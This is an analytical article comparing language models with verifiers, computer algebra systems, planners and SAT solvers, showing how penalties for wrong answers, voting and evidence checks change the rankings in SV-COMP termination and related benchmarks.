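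Some tasks have no answer key. SV-COMP has an expected result for each program, but it also runs a contest for validators, and for most witnesses nobody knows in advance whether they are valid. SV-COMP therefore labels these witnesses by a vote among the validators. If at least two validators reach a decision and at least 75% of those agree, the majority view becomes the expected result. Otherwise the task doesn't count. A three-to-one vote is enough to settle a label, so if three validators share a mistake, the one that is right is penalised unless its developers persuade the community that the vote was wrong, in which case the organisers remove the task. Beyer and Strejček acknowledge that error counts based on these votes may not be completely objective.

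SMT-COMP gives credit for any "sat" or "unsat" on a formula whose status is unknown. If two solvers disagree, and neither has made an error on the formulas with known status, the organisers remove the formula before computing the scores. The solver that was wrong therefore loses no more than the solver that was right. A wrong answer that no other solver contradicts earns full credit.

For unsatisfiable cores, the organisers check the result by running other solvers that made no errors in the same division of the main track. The core is validated only if more of them answer "unsat" than "sat". If they all time out, the core is not validated, but the rules don't specify whether that counts as an error.

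When two tools in VNN-COMP disagree about whether a property holds, the one reporting a violation is judged right only if its counterexample works. The organisers check this by running the network again on the tool's input, ignoring the output the tool recorded. A "holds" verdict therefore stands until another tool disproves it.

Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that this test gave different results on different computers, with some inputs violating a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding can change a network's output slightly, which matters when the output is very close to the limit. The organisers therefore published a tolerant set of results alongside the strict one.

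The tolerant scoring accepts counterexamples that miss by up to a millionth, so it overturns more "holds" verdicts. In the main track, 433 "holds" verdicts went from correct to incorrect: 382 from SobolBox, 19 from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT and two from PyRAT. nnenum and α,β-CROWN lost none. No tool's count of correct "violated" verdicts changed.

Those 19 verdicts are why NNV and nnenum swapped places. NNV's total fell from 796.4 to 697.3, while nnenum's barely changed, from 740.3 to 740.8. The organisers used the strict version for the official placings, so NNV kept fifth place.

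## How do language models compare with verifiers on program termination?

GPT-5 gives the right verdict on more termination tasks than any verifier, but the verifier PROTON scores more points under competition rules. Both results come from an experiment by Sultan and colleagues, who ran five language models on the 2,328 C programs in the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. The ranking depends on how the evaluator treats wrong answers and missing evidence, and on whether a model may answer ten times before giving a final verdict.

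### The experiment

Of the 2,328 programs, 1,527 (65.6%) halt on every input and 801 can run forever. The programs range from toy loops to real-world code and average about 6,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Four of the models write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and CWM, an open model built for research on code. GPT-4o, used as a baseline, does not.

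Every model got the same prompt, with two worked examples, and none was tuned for the task. The prompt included a warning that wrong answers lose points and that a wrong "terminates" loses the most, but it did not include the point values, so a model could not work out that it needed 94.1% confidence to answer.

Sultan and colleagues then applied SV-COMP's scoring system, which deducts 32 points for a wrong "terminates" and 16 for a false alarm. They checked the witnesses with UAutomizer, which verifies programs and can also validate other tools' witnesses.

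For the verifiers, they used the official results of the three medallists, which work in different ways:

- PROTON uses a model checker, CBMC, to look for a program state that recurs, which proves that the program can loop for ever. Its unproven termination checks are only a fallback.
- UAutomizer represents the program as an automaton and rules out paths that no execution can take.
- AProVE translates the program into a simpler system of integer variables and transitions. It then passes that system to two other tools, one that tries to prove termination and one that tries to disprove it.

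### Ten votes as a way to abstain

Sultan and colleagues collected 20 replies from each model for every program and scored them in two ways. For the single-reply score, they picked one reply per program at random. For the voted score, they drew ten replies per program and applied their voting rule, which returns "unknown" if any definite verdicts disagree. They repeated both procedures 100 times and averaged the results.

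The following table works out what voting does to a program that terminates, assuming that all 20 replies contain a verdict.

| Wrong replies among the 20 | Vote is right | Vote is "unknown" | Vote is wrong | Average points, single reply | Average points, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 24% | 76% | 0% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
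| 5 | 2% | 98% | 0% | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | −7.0 | 0.0 |
| 19 | 0% | 50% | 50% | −15.1 | −8.0 |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −16.0 | −16.0 |

Voting turns scattered errors into abstentions. If a model gives the wrong verdict in five replies out of 20, ten draws will almost always include both verdicts, and the resulting abstention carries no penalty. But if the model misreads the program in the same way every time, all ten draws agree on the wrong verdict and the full penalty applies.

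The unanimity rule is slightly too strict for the most reliable answers. A single reply that is 95% likely to be right is just above the break-even confidence, yet voting discards half of those verdicts. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity may produce too many "unknowns" and suggest trying other thresholds.

The rule is lenient in that it ignores "unknown" replies. If nine of the ten replies are "unknown" and the tenth is "terminates", the vote is "terminates". For GPT-4o, which replied "unknown" 26% of the time, a unanimous verdict could come from far fewer than ten votes.

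### Points rise while F1 falls

Voting raised every model's competition score but lowered or barely changed every F1 score. In the table, each arrow runs from the score for a single reply to the score with ten votes.

| Solver | Points, single reply | Points, voting | F1, terminating programs | F1, non-terminating programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – | – |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – | – |
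| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.89 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.78 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.49 → 0.50 |

The highest possible score is 4,079. With a single reply, every model scores below both PROTON and UAutomizer. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude score above UAutomizer and would have finished second and third, and CWM and Qwen score above AProVE.

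F1 moves the other way because Sultan and colleagues count every "unknown" as a mistake. They don't give the formula, but their figures are consistent with treating an "unknown" as the opposite verdict. An "unknown" about a terminating program would then count as a missed case in the F1 for terminating programs and as a false alarm in the F1 for non-terminating programs, lowering both as much as a wrong answer would.

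Qwen shows most clearly how voting gives up correct verdicts to remove errors. Its single replies contain about 270 wrong verdicts, by an estimate explained below. Voting leaves at most about 50 of them but also loses about 240 correct verdicts, roughly one for each error removed. Voting therefore lowers the score if the penalty for an error is less than about one point, and raises it greatly if the penalty is 16 points.

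GPT-4o's F1 scores hardly change with voting because voting also adds verdicts. When a single reply on a program is often "unknown", voting still gives a verdict if the definite replies among the ten agree. This roughly makes up for the correct verdicts lost to disagreement. Voting also removed fewer of GPT-4o's errors. About 120 of its 200 or so wrong verdicts remained, which suggests that it made many of these mistakes consistently.

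### Counting verdicts

Beyer and Strejček's *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* lists, for each medallist, the number of tasks solved, the number of correct verdicts whose witness no validator confirmed, and the number of wrong answers. The remaining tasks are non-answers.

Sultan and colleagues publish rates for the models instead of counts. We can estimate the counts from their F1 scores, "unknown" rates and witness pass rates if we assume that F1 treats "unknown" as the opposite verdict and that the witness statistics exclude "unknown" replies. The estimates reproduce the published "unknown" rates of all five models to within a percentage point, which supports both assumptions. The model figures in the next table are all estimates of this kind, for a single reply.

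| Solver | Correct verdicts | Correct, with a confirmed witness where one is required | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 2,101 | 1,942 | 1 | 226 |
| UAutomizer | 1,671 | 1,667 | 0 | 657 |
| AProVE | 1,049 | 1,006 | 0 | 1,279 |
| GPT-5 | about 2,280 | about 1,820 | about 40 | about 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2,260 | about 1,800 | about 60 | about 10 |
| CWM | about 2,040 | about 1,640 | about 150 | about 140 |
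| Qwen3-32B | about 2,010 | about 1,580 | about 270 | about 50 |
| GPT-4o | about 1,510 | about 1,220 | about 200 | about 620 |

GPT-5 has the most accurate verdicts, at 98%, followed by Claude at 97%, PROTON at 90%, CWM at 88%, Qwen at 86% and UAutomizer at 72%. AProVE is last at 45%, below the 66% that a program would get by always printing "terminates". However, UAutomizer and AProVE gave no wrong answers.

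If a correct "does not terminate" counts only with a confirmed witness, PROTON leads with 83%, ahead of GPT-5 with 78% and Claude with 77%. This requirement reverses the ranking even without a penalty for wrong answers. Under it, PROTON has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5's single replies, so it leads at every penalty.

If every correct verdict instead earns one point, with or without a witness, GPT-5 and PROTON tie when a wrong answer loses between four and five points, because GPT-5 has about 180 more correct verdicts and about 40 more wrong ones. GPT-5 and UAutomizer tie at about 16 points, almost exactly SV-COMP's ratio of penalty to reward. An evaluator who accepts verdicts without witnesses would prefer GPT-5 to PROTON only under a mild penalty, but would prefer it to UAutomizer under nearly any penalty in common use.

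With voting, GPT-5 gives about 2,260 correct verdicts and between zero and 17 wrong ones. The published figures are too coarse to narrow that range. If GPT-5 made no errors, it would lead at every penalty, but with 17 it would tie with PROTON at a penalty of about ten points per error.

A large part of GPT-5's failures were on multi-threaded programs, which make up about 6% of the tasks. It failed on 15% of them, or about 20 programs, mostly with false alarms. It hardly ever failed on programs about simple loops, arrays or recursion. The programs it wrongly reported as terminating were also longer, averaging about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly reported as terminating.

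### Small subcategories and large swings

The competition scores also differ from these counts because SV-COMP weights its four termination subcategories equally, even though their sizes differ widely. The subcategory for programs that do arithmetic on individual bits has only 34 tasks, while "Other" has about 1,820. A point in the bit-level subcategory therefore adds 17 points to the final score, compared with about a third of a point for one in "Other".

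PROTON leads GPT-5 with voting by 165 points. A single false alarm on one of the 34 bit-level programs would have lowered PROTON's score by at least 274 points and put GPT-5 first. The same error by GPT-5 would have put it behind UAutomizer. The order of the top three or four solvers is therefore weak evidence of which is generally better. GPT-5's voted score varies by only about 47 points (one standard deviation) between draws of replies, but that figure doesn't include variation from the choice of programs.

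The weighting also explains why GPT-4o scores over 5,000 points less than Qwen on single replies, even though it makes fewer errors (about 200 compared with 270) and a smaller share of them are wrong "terminates" verdicts. Without weighting, the estimated counts would give GPT-4o about −2,200 points and Qwen about −4,900. Qwen's errors must be mostly in the large subcategory, where each one lowers the score only slightly, and more of GPT-4o's must be in the small ones.

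The same effect applies to verifiers. In the following year's results (SV-COMP, 2026), AProVE earned 8 of the 57 possible points on the bit-level programs, and UAutomizer earned 50. If AProVE had matched UAutomizer on those 34 tasks, its final score would have been about 660 points higher, enough to take second place from UAutomizer.

### Correct verdicts with failed witnesses

Language models often predict correctly that a program can run forever but fail to give a valid witness, which describes how. UAutomizer accepted the witness for 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts, 40.7% of Claude's, 30.6% of CWM's, 27.3% of GPT-4o's and 24.8% of Qwen's.

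The verifiers did much better. All 159 of PROTON's unconfirmed verdicts must be "does not terminate", since "terminates" needs no witness in this category. PROTON gave 2,101 correct verdicts, of which at most 1,527 can be "terminates", so at least 574 were "does not terminate". This puts the confirmation rate for its "does not terminate" verdicts between 72% and 80%. By the same reasoning, UAutomizer's rate was at least 97%, though its own validator was one of those that could confirm its witnesses.

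Bad formatting explains little of the gap. None of GPT-5's or GPT-4o's witnesses had formatting errors, and the rate was 5% for Claude and Qwen and 25% for CWM. Most failed witnesses are well-formed graphs that describe an impossible execution. One of the test programs comes down to this:

```
int i = any_integer();
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) {
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

If `i` starts at −5 or below, it climbs to −5 and stays there forever. In one reply, CWM gave a witness whose cycle runs `i = i + 1` on every pass. No execution can repeat that cycle forever, because `i` either stops at −5, where the program skips the addition, or reaches zero and leaves the loop. In another reply, CWM left the addition out of the cycle, and the witness was correct.

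Sultan and colleagues suspected that the graph format was part of the difficulty, so they tried a simpler kind of evidence. They told the models that a program could run forever and asked for a formula describing the inputs on which it does. For the program above, the answer is `i <= -5`. Z3, a symbolic solver, checked whether the formula was equivalent to a human-written one.

On 40 short programs, Claude's formula was right in 87% of replies and its graph in 80%. CWM and Qwen showed a similar difference. The formula test was stricter in one respect, because a formula had to cover every input that makes the program loop for ever, while a graph needed only one infinite path. For example, one program loops for ever whenever `i` starts between −5 and 5. CWM's graph for it was correct, but its formula, `i = 0`, failed because it left out the other looping inputs.

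The 80% for graphs is about twice Claude's rate on the whole benchmark, so the format cannot be the main obstacle. The 40 programs were short and had at most two input variables. On the whole benchmark, programs averaged about 4,900 tokens when GPT-5's witness was accepted and about 10,400 when it was rejected. Claude also did worse on another 40 programs with products and squares, where 77% of its formulas were right. Most of its wrong formulas there left out a condition checked before the loop or covered only some of the inputs that make the program loop forever.

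An evaluator who trusts the verdicts might credit them even where the witnesses failed. That would add points to both GPT-5 and PROTON, but the published results do not show which subcategories the failures are in. If the failures are distributed like the non-terminating programs, GPT-5 with voting would score about 3,840 points, PROTON about 3,800 and Claude about 3,760. Under other plausible distributions, PROTON would stay ahead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which of the two would lead.

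### "Terminates" without a proof

Failed witnesses lower the models' scores only a little because non-terminating programs account for few of the available points. The maximum of 4,079 points implies that the 801 non-terminating programs are worth 577 points and the 1,527 terminating ones 3,502. About 86% of the points therefore reward verdicts of termination, for which nobody checks evidence.

Only the penalty for wrong answers keeps a solver from scoring well by always printing "terminates". Without it, such a solver would score 3,502, more than UAutomizer and 18 points less than GPT-5 with voting. With the penalty of 32 points for each non-terminating program, it would score about −15,000.

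PROTON also benefits from the lack of proof. Lommen and Giesl, in *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)*, give a small loop that illustrates how:

```
while (x1 < x2 && x1 > 0) {
    x1 = 3 * x1;
    x2 = 2 * x2;
}
```

Both variables start at arbitrary integers. The loop always ends, because a positive number that is repeatedly tripled eventually exceeds one that is repeatedly doubled. PROTON and AProVE both report termination, while UAutomizer cannot prove it. If the condition `x1 > 0` is removed and the integers are unbounded, the loop can run forever, for example from `x1 = -1` and `x2 = 1`. PROTON still reports termination for the altered loop, while UAutomizer proves that it does not terminate.

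So PROTON's correct answer to the first loop was not evidence that it had found a reason for termination. In that respect its "terminates" resembles a language model's, but PROTON was wrong far less often. It gave one wrong answer in total on the 2,328 tasks, while GPT-5's single replies contained an estimated 13 wrong "terminates" verdicts and about 25 false alarms. For a user who requires a proof, the better comparison is with UAutomizer and AProVE, which made no errors but gave no verdict on 28% and 55% of the tasks, respectively.

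An evaluator could also ask for evidence of termination. One common form is a ranking function, a shrinking quantity that can be used to prove termination. Sultan and colleagues note that other researchers have already used language models to propose such functions. The evaluator could then use a checker and count any unsupported "terminates" as a non-answer, so the size of the penalty for wrong answers would matter much less.

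### How fair was the comparison?

Some of the conditions favoured the models. Sultan and colleagues chose ten votes because they found it a "sweet spot" between too few "unknowns" and too many. If they judged this by scores on the same 2,328 programs, the voted scores would be somewhat inflated, because they chose the setting that worked best on those programs. This would not affect the single-reply scores, none of which beats UAutomizer.

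The models also probably used much more computing than the verifiers. Claude read about 10,500 tokens and wrote about 1,400 for each reply, so ten replies took about 119,000 tokens per program, or 276 million for the whole benchmark. GPT-5's total is unknown because OpenAI's interface does not show its reasoning tokens. PROTON averaged about 44 seconds of processor time on the tasks it solved, and UAutomizer about 39. Sultan and colleagues did not try to equalize the amount of computing; they say that they compare absolute performance.

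Other conditions put the models at a disadvantage. Sultan and colleagues used only one of the competition's validators, so their scores for the models are probably a little low. Beyer and Strejček explain that the verifiers' developers can submit their tools repeatedly before the deadline, look at the results on the competition's tasks and fix bugs. The language models got one prompt that nobody had tuned to the benchmark.

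A more serious worry is that the models had seen the answers. SV-COMP's programs and expected verdicts are in a public repository, and a model may have memorized some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this, of varying strength:

- The models could describe the looping inputs in a format that does not appear online. This is good evidence of reasoning, but it comes from short programs that the models knew to be non-terminating.
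- Renaming functions and variables did not hurt the models. This test used another benchmark, so it doesn't show whether they had memorized SV-COMP's programs.
- The models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-4o did much worse than the reasoning models. Both would be expected if the models were reasoning, but a model that had memorized only some of the answers could show the same pattern.
- Many correct verdicts came with invalid witnesses. Sultan and colleagues read this as incomplete reasoning, but a model that remembered only the verdict would also have to invent a witness, and would often get it wrong.

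A stronger test would use new programs, or familiar programs with small edits that change the answer, like the deletion of `x1 > 0` above. Sultan and colleagues leave tests with rewritten and automatically generated programs to future work. They present their results as a description of how models behave on SV-COMP-style tasks, not as proof of general reasoning about programs.

### Since the 2025 competition

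The verifiers ranked in the same order in 2026 as in 2025. On SV-COMP's 2,146 termination tasks in 2026, PROTON came first with 3,368 of 3,734 possible points, followed by UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. PROTON earned 90% of the maximum in both years, while UAutomizer fell from 82% to 70%. GPT-5 with voting earned 86% of the maximum in 2025, but the tasks have changed since, so its score can't be placed in the 2026 ranking.

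The models also keep changing, and later ones may score higher than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most informative follow-up would run a newer model on the 2026 tasks and report how many of its verdicts were correct, wrong and "unknown" in each subcategory, which would make most of the estimates above unnecessary.

Sultan and colleagues finished too late for the 2026 competition and suggest that language models could enter in 2027. The usual memory limit would be an obstacle, since each verifier gets 15 GB and the 32 billion parameters of Qwen3-32B take up 64 GB at the common precision of two bytes each. An official entry would need either a much smaller model or separate rules on computing resources.

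## What do comparisons in integration, planning and satisfiability show?

In the termination experiment, most of the points went to "terminates" verdicts that came without evidence. In symbolic integration, planning and satisfiability, most answers are formulas, plans or assignments that a program can usually check quickly. Researchers in these fields often count a wrong answer as an unsolved task, like a timeout, with no penalty. This scoring is fair to a user who checks each answer before relying on it. For a user who skips the check, or who needs a kind of answer that is hard to check, the solvers can rank differently on the same results.

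### Integration: a neural network against Mathematica

To integrate a function f symbolically, a solver has to find a formula F whose derivative is f. Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica do this with many algorithms and rules. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) treated integration as translation. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on tens of millions of functions paired with their integrals. They did the same for differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives.

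Each test integral was made by generating a random formula and differentiating it, and the solver was given the derivative to integrate. Mathematica had 30 seconds for each of 500 problems. It failed if it timed out, stopped without an answer, or returned an answer containing an integral or a special function (a named function other than the usual powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions). Only about a fifth of its failures were timeouts, and with a three-minute limit, timeouts made up a tenth of failures.

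The network generated 1, 10 or 50 candidate answers per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. The table converts the published percentages to counts out of 500.

| | Mathematica, solved | Network, one candidate: right / wrong | Network, 50 candidates: solved | Penalty at which one candidate ties with Mathematica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals | 420 | 492 / 8 | 498 | 9 |
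| First-order differential equations | 386 | 406 / 94 | 485 | 0.2 |
| Second-order differential equations | 308 | 204 / 296 | 405 | None, Mathematica always leads |

The last column assumes that all of Mathematica's failures were non-answers. For the integrals, this agrees with *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025), which reviews the experiment and reports that only the transformers gave incorrect answers. The paper also criticizes Lample and Charton for treating timeouts and incorrect output alike.

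The network still leads on integrals under a fairly heavy penalty for wrong answers, because it made so few errors. At SV-COMP's ratio of 16, however, the network scores 492 − 128 = 364 with a single unchecked candidate per problem, which is less than Mathematica's 420. On first-order equations, a penalty of a quarter of a point is enough to put Mathematica ahead.

### Checking by differentiation

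None of those penalties applies to a user who checks the candidates. Differentiation follows fixed rules and is fast even for long formulas, so a program can differentiate each candidate and compare the result with the original function. Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, give an example in which a solver has to integrate x⁷cos(x⁴) and proposes ¼x⁴sin(x⁴). The derivative of this candidate is

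x⁷cos(x⁴) + x³sin(x⁴),

which has an extra term, so the program rejects it. Adding ¼cos(x⁴) to the candidate cancels the extra term and gives a correct integral.

A list of 49 wrong candidates and one right one is therefore as useful as the right one alone, apart from the time needed to check it. With 50 checked candidates, the network gives more correct answers than Mathematica in every row of the table and no wrong ones, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

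Without the check, the user has 50 formulas and cannot tell which are right. If she takes the network's top-ranked formula, she can expect results close to those for a single candidate. About 1.6% of her integrals and about 59% of her solutions to second-order equations would be wrong.

The check has limits too. It has to establish that two formulas are equal, and no algorithm can do this for all formulas built from the usual functions. If the simplifying program fails to recognize a right answer, that answer becomes a non-answer. Checking many candidates also takes time. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) needed about five minutes to check one candidate for each of 3,000 problems, and more than two hours to check 50 for each.

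### Which integrals are in the test?

Soon after the experiment, Davis published a review, *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019), objecting that the experiment covered only a narrow class of problems. Differentiation tends to make formulas much longer, so a test built by differentiating the answers consists mostly of long functions with short integrals. The functions averaged 70 symbols and their integrals 21. Davis considers such problems a niche that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prioritize.

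Every function in the test also had an elementary integral, one that can be written with the usual functions, but most complicated functions do not. Davis argues that the network would still give an answer for these, which would have to be wrong, while Mathematica would presumably give up or time out. If a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would win on random functions by an enormous margin.

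The published success rates show how few such functions it would take. Suppose a share q of the functions has no elementary integral, and the network submits one unchecked candidate each time. Its average lead over Mathematica per function is

(1 − q)(0.984 − 0.016λ − 0.840) − qλ.

At λ = 1, the network's lead disappears when q reaches 11%, and at λ = 5, it disappears when q reaches 1.3%. If the user checks the candidates, both solvers score zero on the impossible functions, and the network keeps its lead for any q below 100%.

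How the problems are generated matters as much as the penalty. Lample and Charton also built a forward set by generating random functions and keeping those that SymPy, an open-source computer algebra system, could integrate. SymPy solves all of that set by construction, but only 30% of the backward set. The network trained on every kind of data solves 89.1% of the forward set and 98.1% of the backward set with one candidate. The ranking therefore reverses between the two sets under the same scoring rule.

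The training data also affects the score. A network trained only on backward-built examples solved 18.9% of the forward set with one candidate answer per problem. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) warns that many generated examples are so similar that a random split may put near-copies of the test problems in the training data. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) used eight learned models and accepted any answer that passed the check. The models solved 99.79% of the problems and Mathematica solved 98.30%, a much smaller gap than Lample and Charton's.

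Whether an answer with special functions counts as a success is also disputed, and depends on who needs the answer. Lample and Charton counted such answers as failures, although they can be mathematically correct. An older benchmark by Charlwood counted them as successes. According to *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions in Mixed Towers* (2026), the benchmark's scorecard credited Mathematica with seven successes out of ten and Maple with four, but several of these successes used elliptic integrals or complex numbers that a calculus student could not work with.

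### Small changes to easy problems

Welleck and colleagues tested Lample and Charton's trained network on much simpler functions. It correctly integrated 30cos(39x), but for 17cos(83x) it answered sin(83x)/17 instead of 17sin(83x)/83. It also integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but failed on their sum, although the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. The table gives the share of problems on which every candidate answer was wrong.

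| Type of problem | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴² times a whole number | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Cosines such as 17cos(83x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| Sum of two powers of x that it can integrate separately | 84.9% | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Sum of four such powers | 99.8% | 97.4% | 86.2% |

These rates may be slightly too low, because Welleck and colleagues counted a candidate as correct when the check timed out.

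On the cosine problems, a user who submitted the first candidate unchecked at λ = 16 would score −379 points per 100 problems. Checking that candidate would raise the score to +72, and checking 50 candidates per problem would raise it to +89. For sums of powers, checking prevents the losses but leaves most problems unsolved.

The network's confidence is a poor substitute for the check. Welleck and colleagues generated 500 candidate answers to each of a set of simple problems. The network gave its first candidate an average probability of 94% on problems where none of the 500 was right, and 92% where at least one was. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold would therefore not have removed the problems that the network could not solve.

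### Newer comparisons with computer algebra

General-purpose language models have since overtaken SymPy on some benchmarks. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) expanded 100 problems on integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions into 35,368 in total by adding symbols or numbers, or by inserting complicated expressions that equal 1. Each model had one attempt per problem, and its score was the share it got right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model working without code, had the highest overall score.

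| Problems | SymPy | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 originals | 100% | 95% |
| With added symbols | 56.7% | 75.9% |
| With added numbers | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| With inserted expressions equal to 1 | 21.9% | 84.7% |
| All | 39.2% | 78.5% |

SymPy's perfect score on the originals is a selection effect, because the researchers had used computer algebra to validate those problems when choosing them. On this benchmark, the language model handled the inserted expressions far better than SymPy did, contrary to one of Davis's predictions. He had argued that rule-based systems easily remove disguises such as sin²(u) + cos²(u), while Lample and Charton's network would probably fail on them.

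Shalyt and colleagues do not separate wrong answers from non-answers. If all of Gemini's failures were wrong answers and all of SymPy's were non-answers, the two would tie at a penalty of 39.3/21.5, or about 1.8. With any other split, the tying penalty would be higher or Gemini would lead at every penalty. SymPy solved every original problem, so no penalty can put Gemini ahead there.

Computer algebra still outperforms small, specialized networks in some comparisons. *Func-JEPA* (Moreno Arcas, 2026) describes a learned integrator built on a network trained on a single laptop, and reports that computer algebra remains stronger on standard integration benchmarks. The learned parts are accurate only to within a few percent, so the system uses them to propose candidates and verifies every solution it reports, either with SymPy or numerically.

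Newer systems combine the two kinds of solver. In the system by Belyy and colleagues, a language model proposes an integral and a computer algebra system checks it. If the check fails, the model tries again with feedback or rewrites the problem in an easier form. On about 1,500 hard integrals, the best models did well on the first attempt, and both kinds of retry added verified solutions. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the estimated cost per 100 integrals is $56 for the first attempt and $170 for the full procedure.

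The check cannot confirm that a function has no elementary integral. One of Charlwood's fifty integrals is of this kind. FriCAS, a computer algebra system, returned it unevaluated, and the method proposed in *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions in Mixed Towers* could not certify that no elementary integral exists. A solver's failure to find an integral is weak evidence that none exists. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) lists 685 functions built from trigonometric expressions that Mathematica failed to integrate, but Sage solved 502 of them and FriCAS solved the other 183.

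### Planning: language models against LAMA and newer planners

A planning task consists of a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal. The solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, such as loading a package onto a truck in Paris, driving to London and unloading it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with three symbolic planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

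| Solver | Tasks solved | Solved with names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

For each task, planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory, and language models had one attempt without tools. The program VAL then simulated the plan, and the task counted as solved only if every action was possible and the last one reached the goal. An invalid plan, a missing plan and a timeout all scored zero.

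The researchers don't report how many of the language models' failures were invalid plans, so the penalty λ at which each model would tie with a planner is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks and leads Scorpion Maidu by 11. If all 115 failures were invalid plans and the planner gave none, the two would tie at λ = 11/115, or about 0.1. If only 11 were invalid, they would tie at λ = 1. At λ = 16, a single invalid plan would put Gemini behind. GPT-5 leads LAMA by only one task, so two invalid plans would put it behind at λ = 1.

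These penalties matter only to someone who acts on a plan without checking it. VAL needs only the task description and the plan, so a user can run it as the researchers did. If VAL rejects a plan, the user loses time but can ask for another plan or try a planner. Trying a planner can help because the solvers do well on different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Running both solvers on every task and accepting any valid plan would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks.

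If someone executes an invalid plan, the damage depends on whether the actions can be undone. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, a robot can put a misplaced block back. In Sokoban, where the robot can push boxes but not pull them, one wrong push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the goal unreachable. A validator such as VAL checks a plan only against the task description. If the description omits a road closure, VAL will accept an otherwise valid plan that uses the road, whether a planner or a language model wrote it.

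If a task has no plan, VAL can reject every plan a model proposes, but it can't show that no plan exists. A symbolic planner could prove this by searching every state the actions can reach, though on a large task it would probably run out of time or memory first. Corrêa and colleagues count a task as solved only if the solver returns a valid plan, so a solver gets no credit for correctly reporting that there isn't one.

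Suppose an evaluator adds 360 tasks that have no plan and gives one point for a correct "no plan exists". A language model matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solutions on the original tasks, checks its plans, and reports "no plan exists" whenever it finds no valid one. If all the original tasks have plans, the model gets 245 + 360 = 605 answers right and 115 wrong. A planner that matches Scorpion Maidu's 234 solutions and leaves everything else unanswered ties with the model at λ = 371/115, or about 3.2. The penalty now affects the ranking even though the model checks every plan, because nobody has checked its claims that no plan exists.

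Accuracy also doesn't measure computing time or energy. Corrêa and colleagues report that the planners typically solve tasks within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy. A rule that penalised time or energy use would strongly favour the planners. The ranking also depends on the names in the task description. When the researchers replaced them with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 solutions and fell behind Scorpion Maidu even with no penalty applied.

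### Satisfiability: finding an assignment or claiming there is none

In 3-SAT, a formula is a set of clauses, each listing three conditions on yes-or-no variables. The solver has to choose values that meet at least one condition in every clause, or report that no choice works. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presented such formulas as restaurant-ordering problems. Each diner is satisfied if the order includes a food she likes or leaves out one she dislikes, and the model has to satisfy everyone or return an empty order if that is impossible.

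The test set had about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables, and the SAT solver MiniSAT provided the answer key. As the number of clauses per variable rises, random formulas go from nearly always having a solution to hardly ever having one. For large formulas, this change happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and SAT solvers take longest near that point. Most of the language models did well on either side of this hard region but dropped to about 10% accuracy within it. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones.

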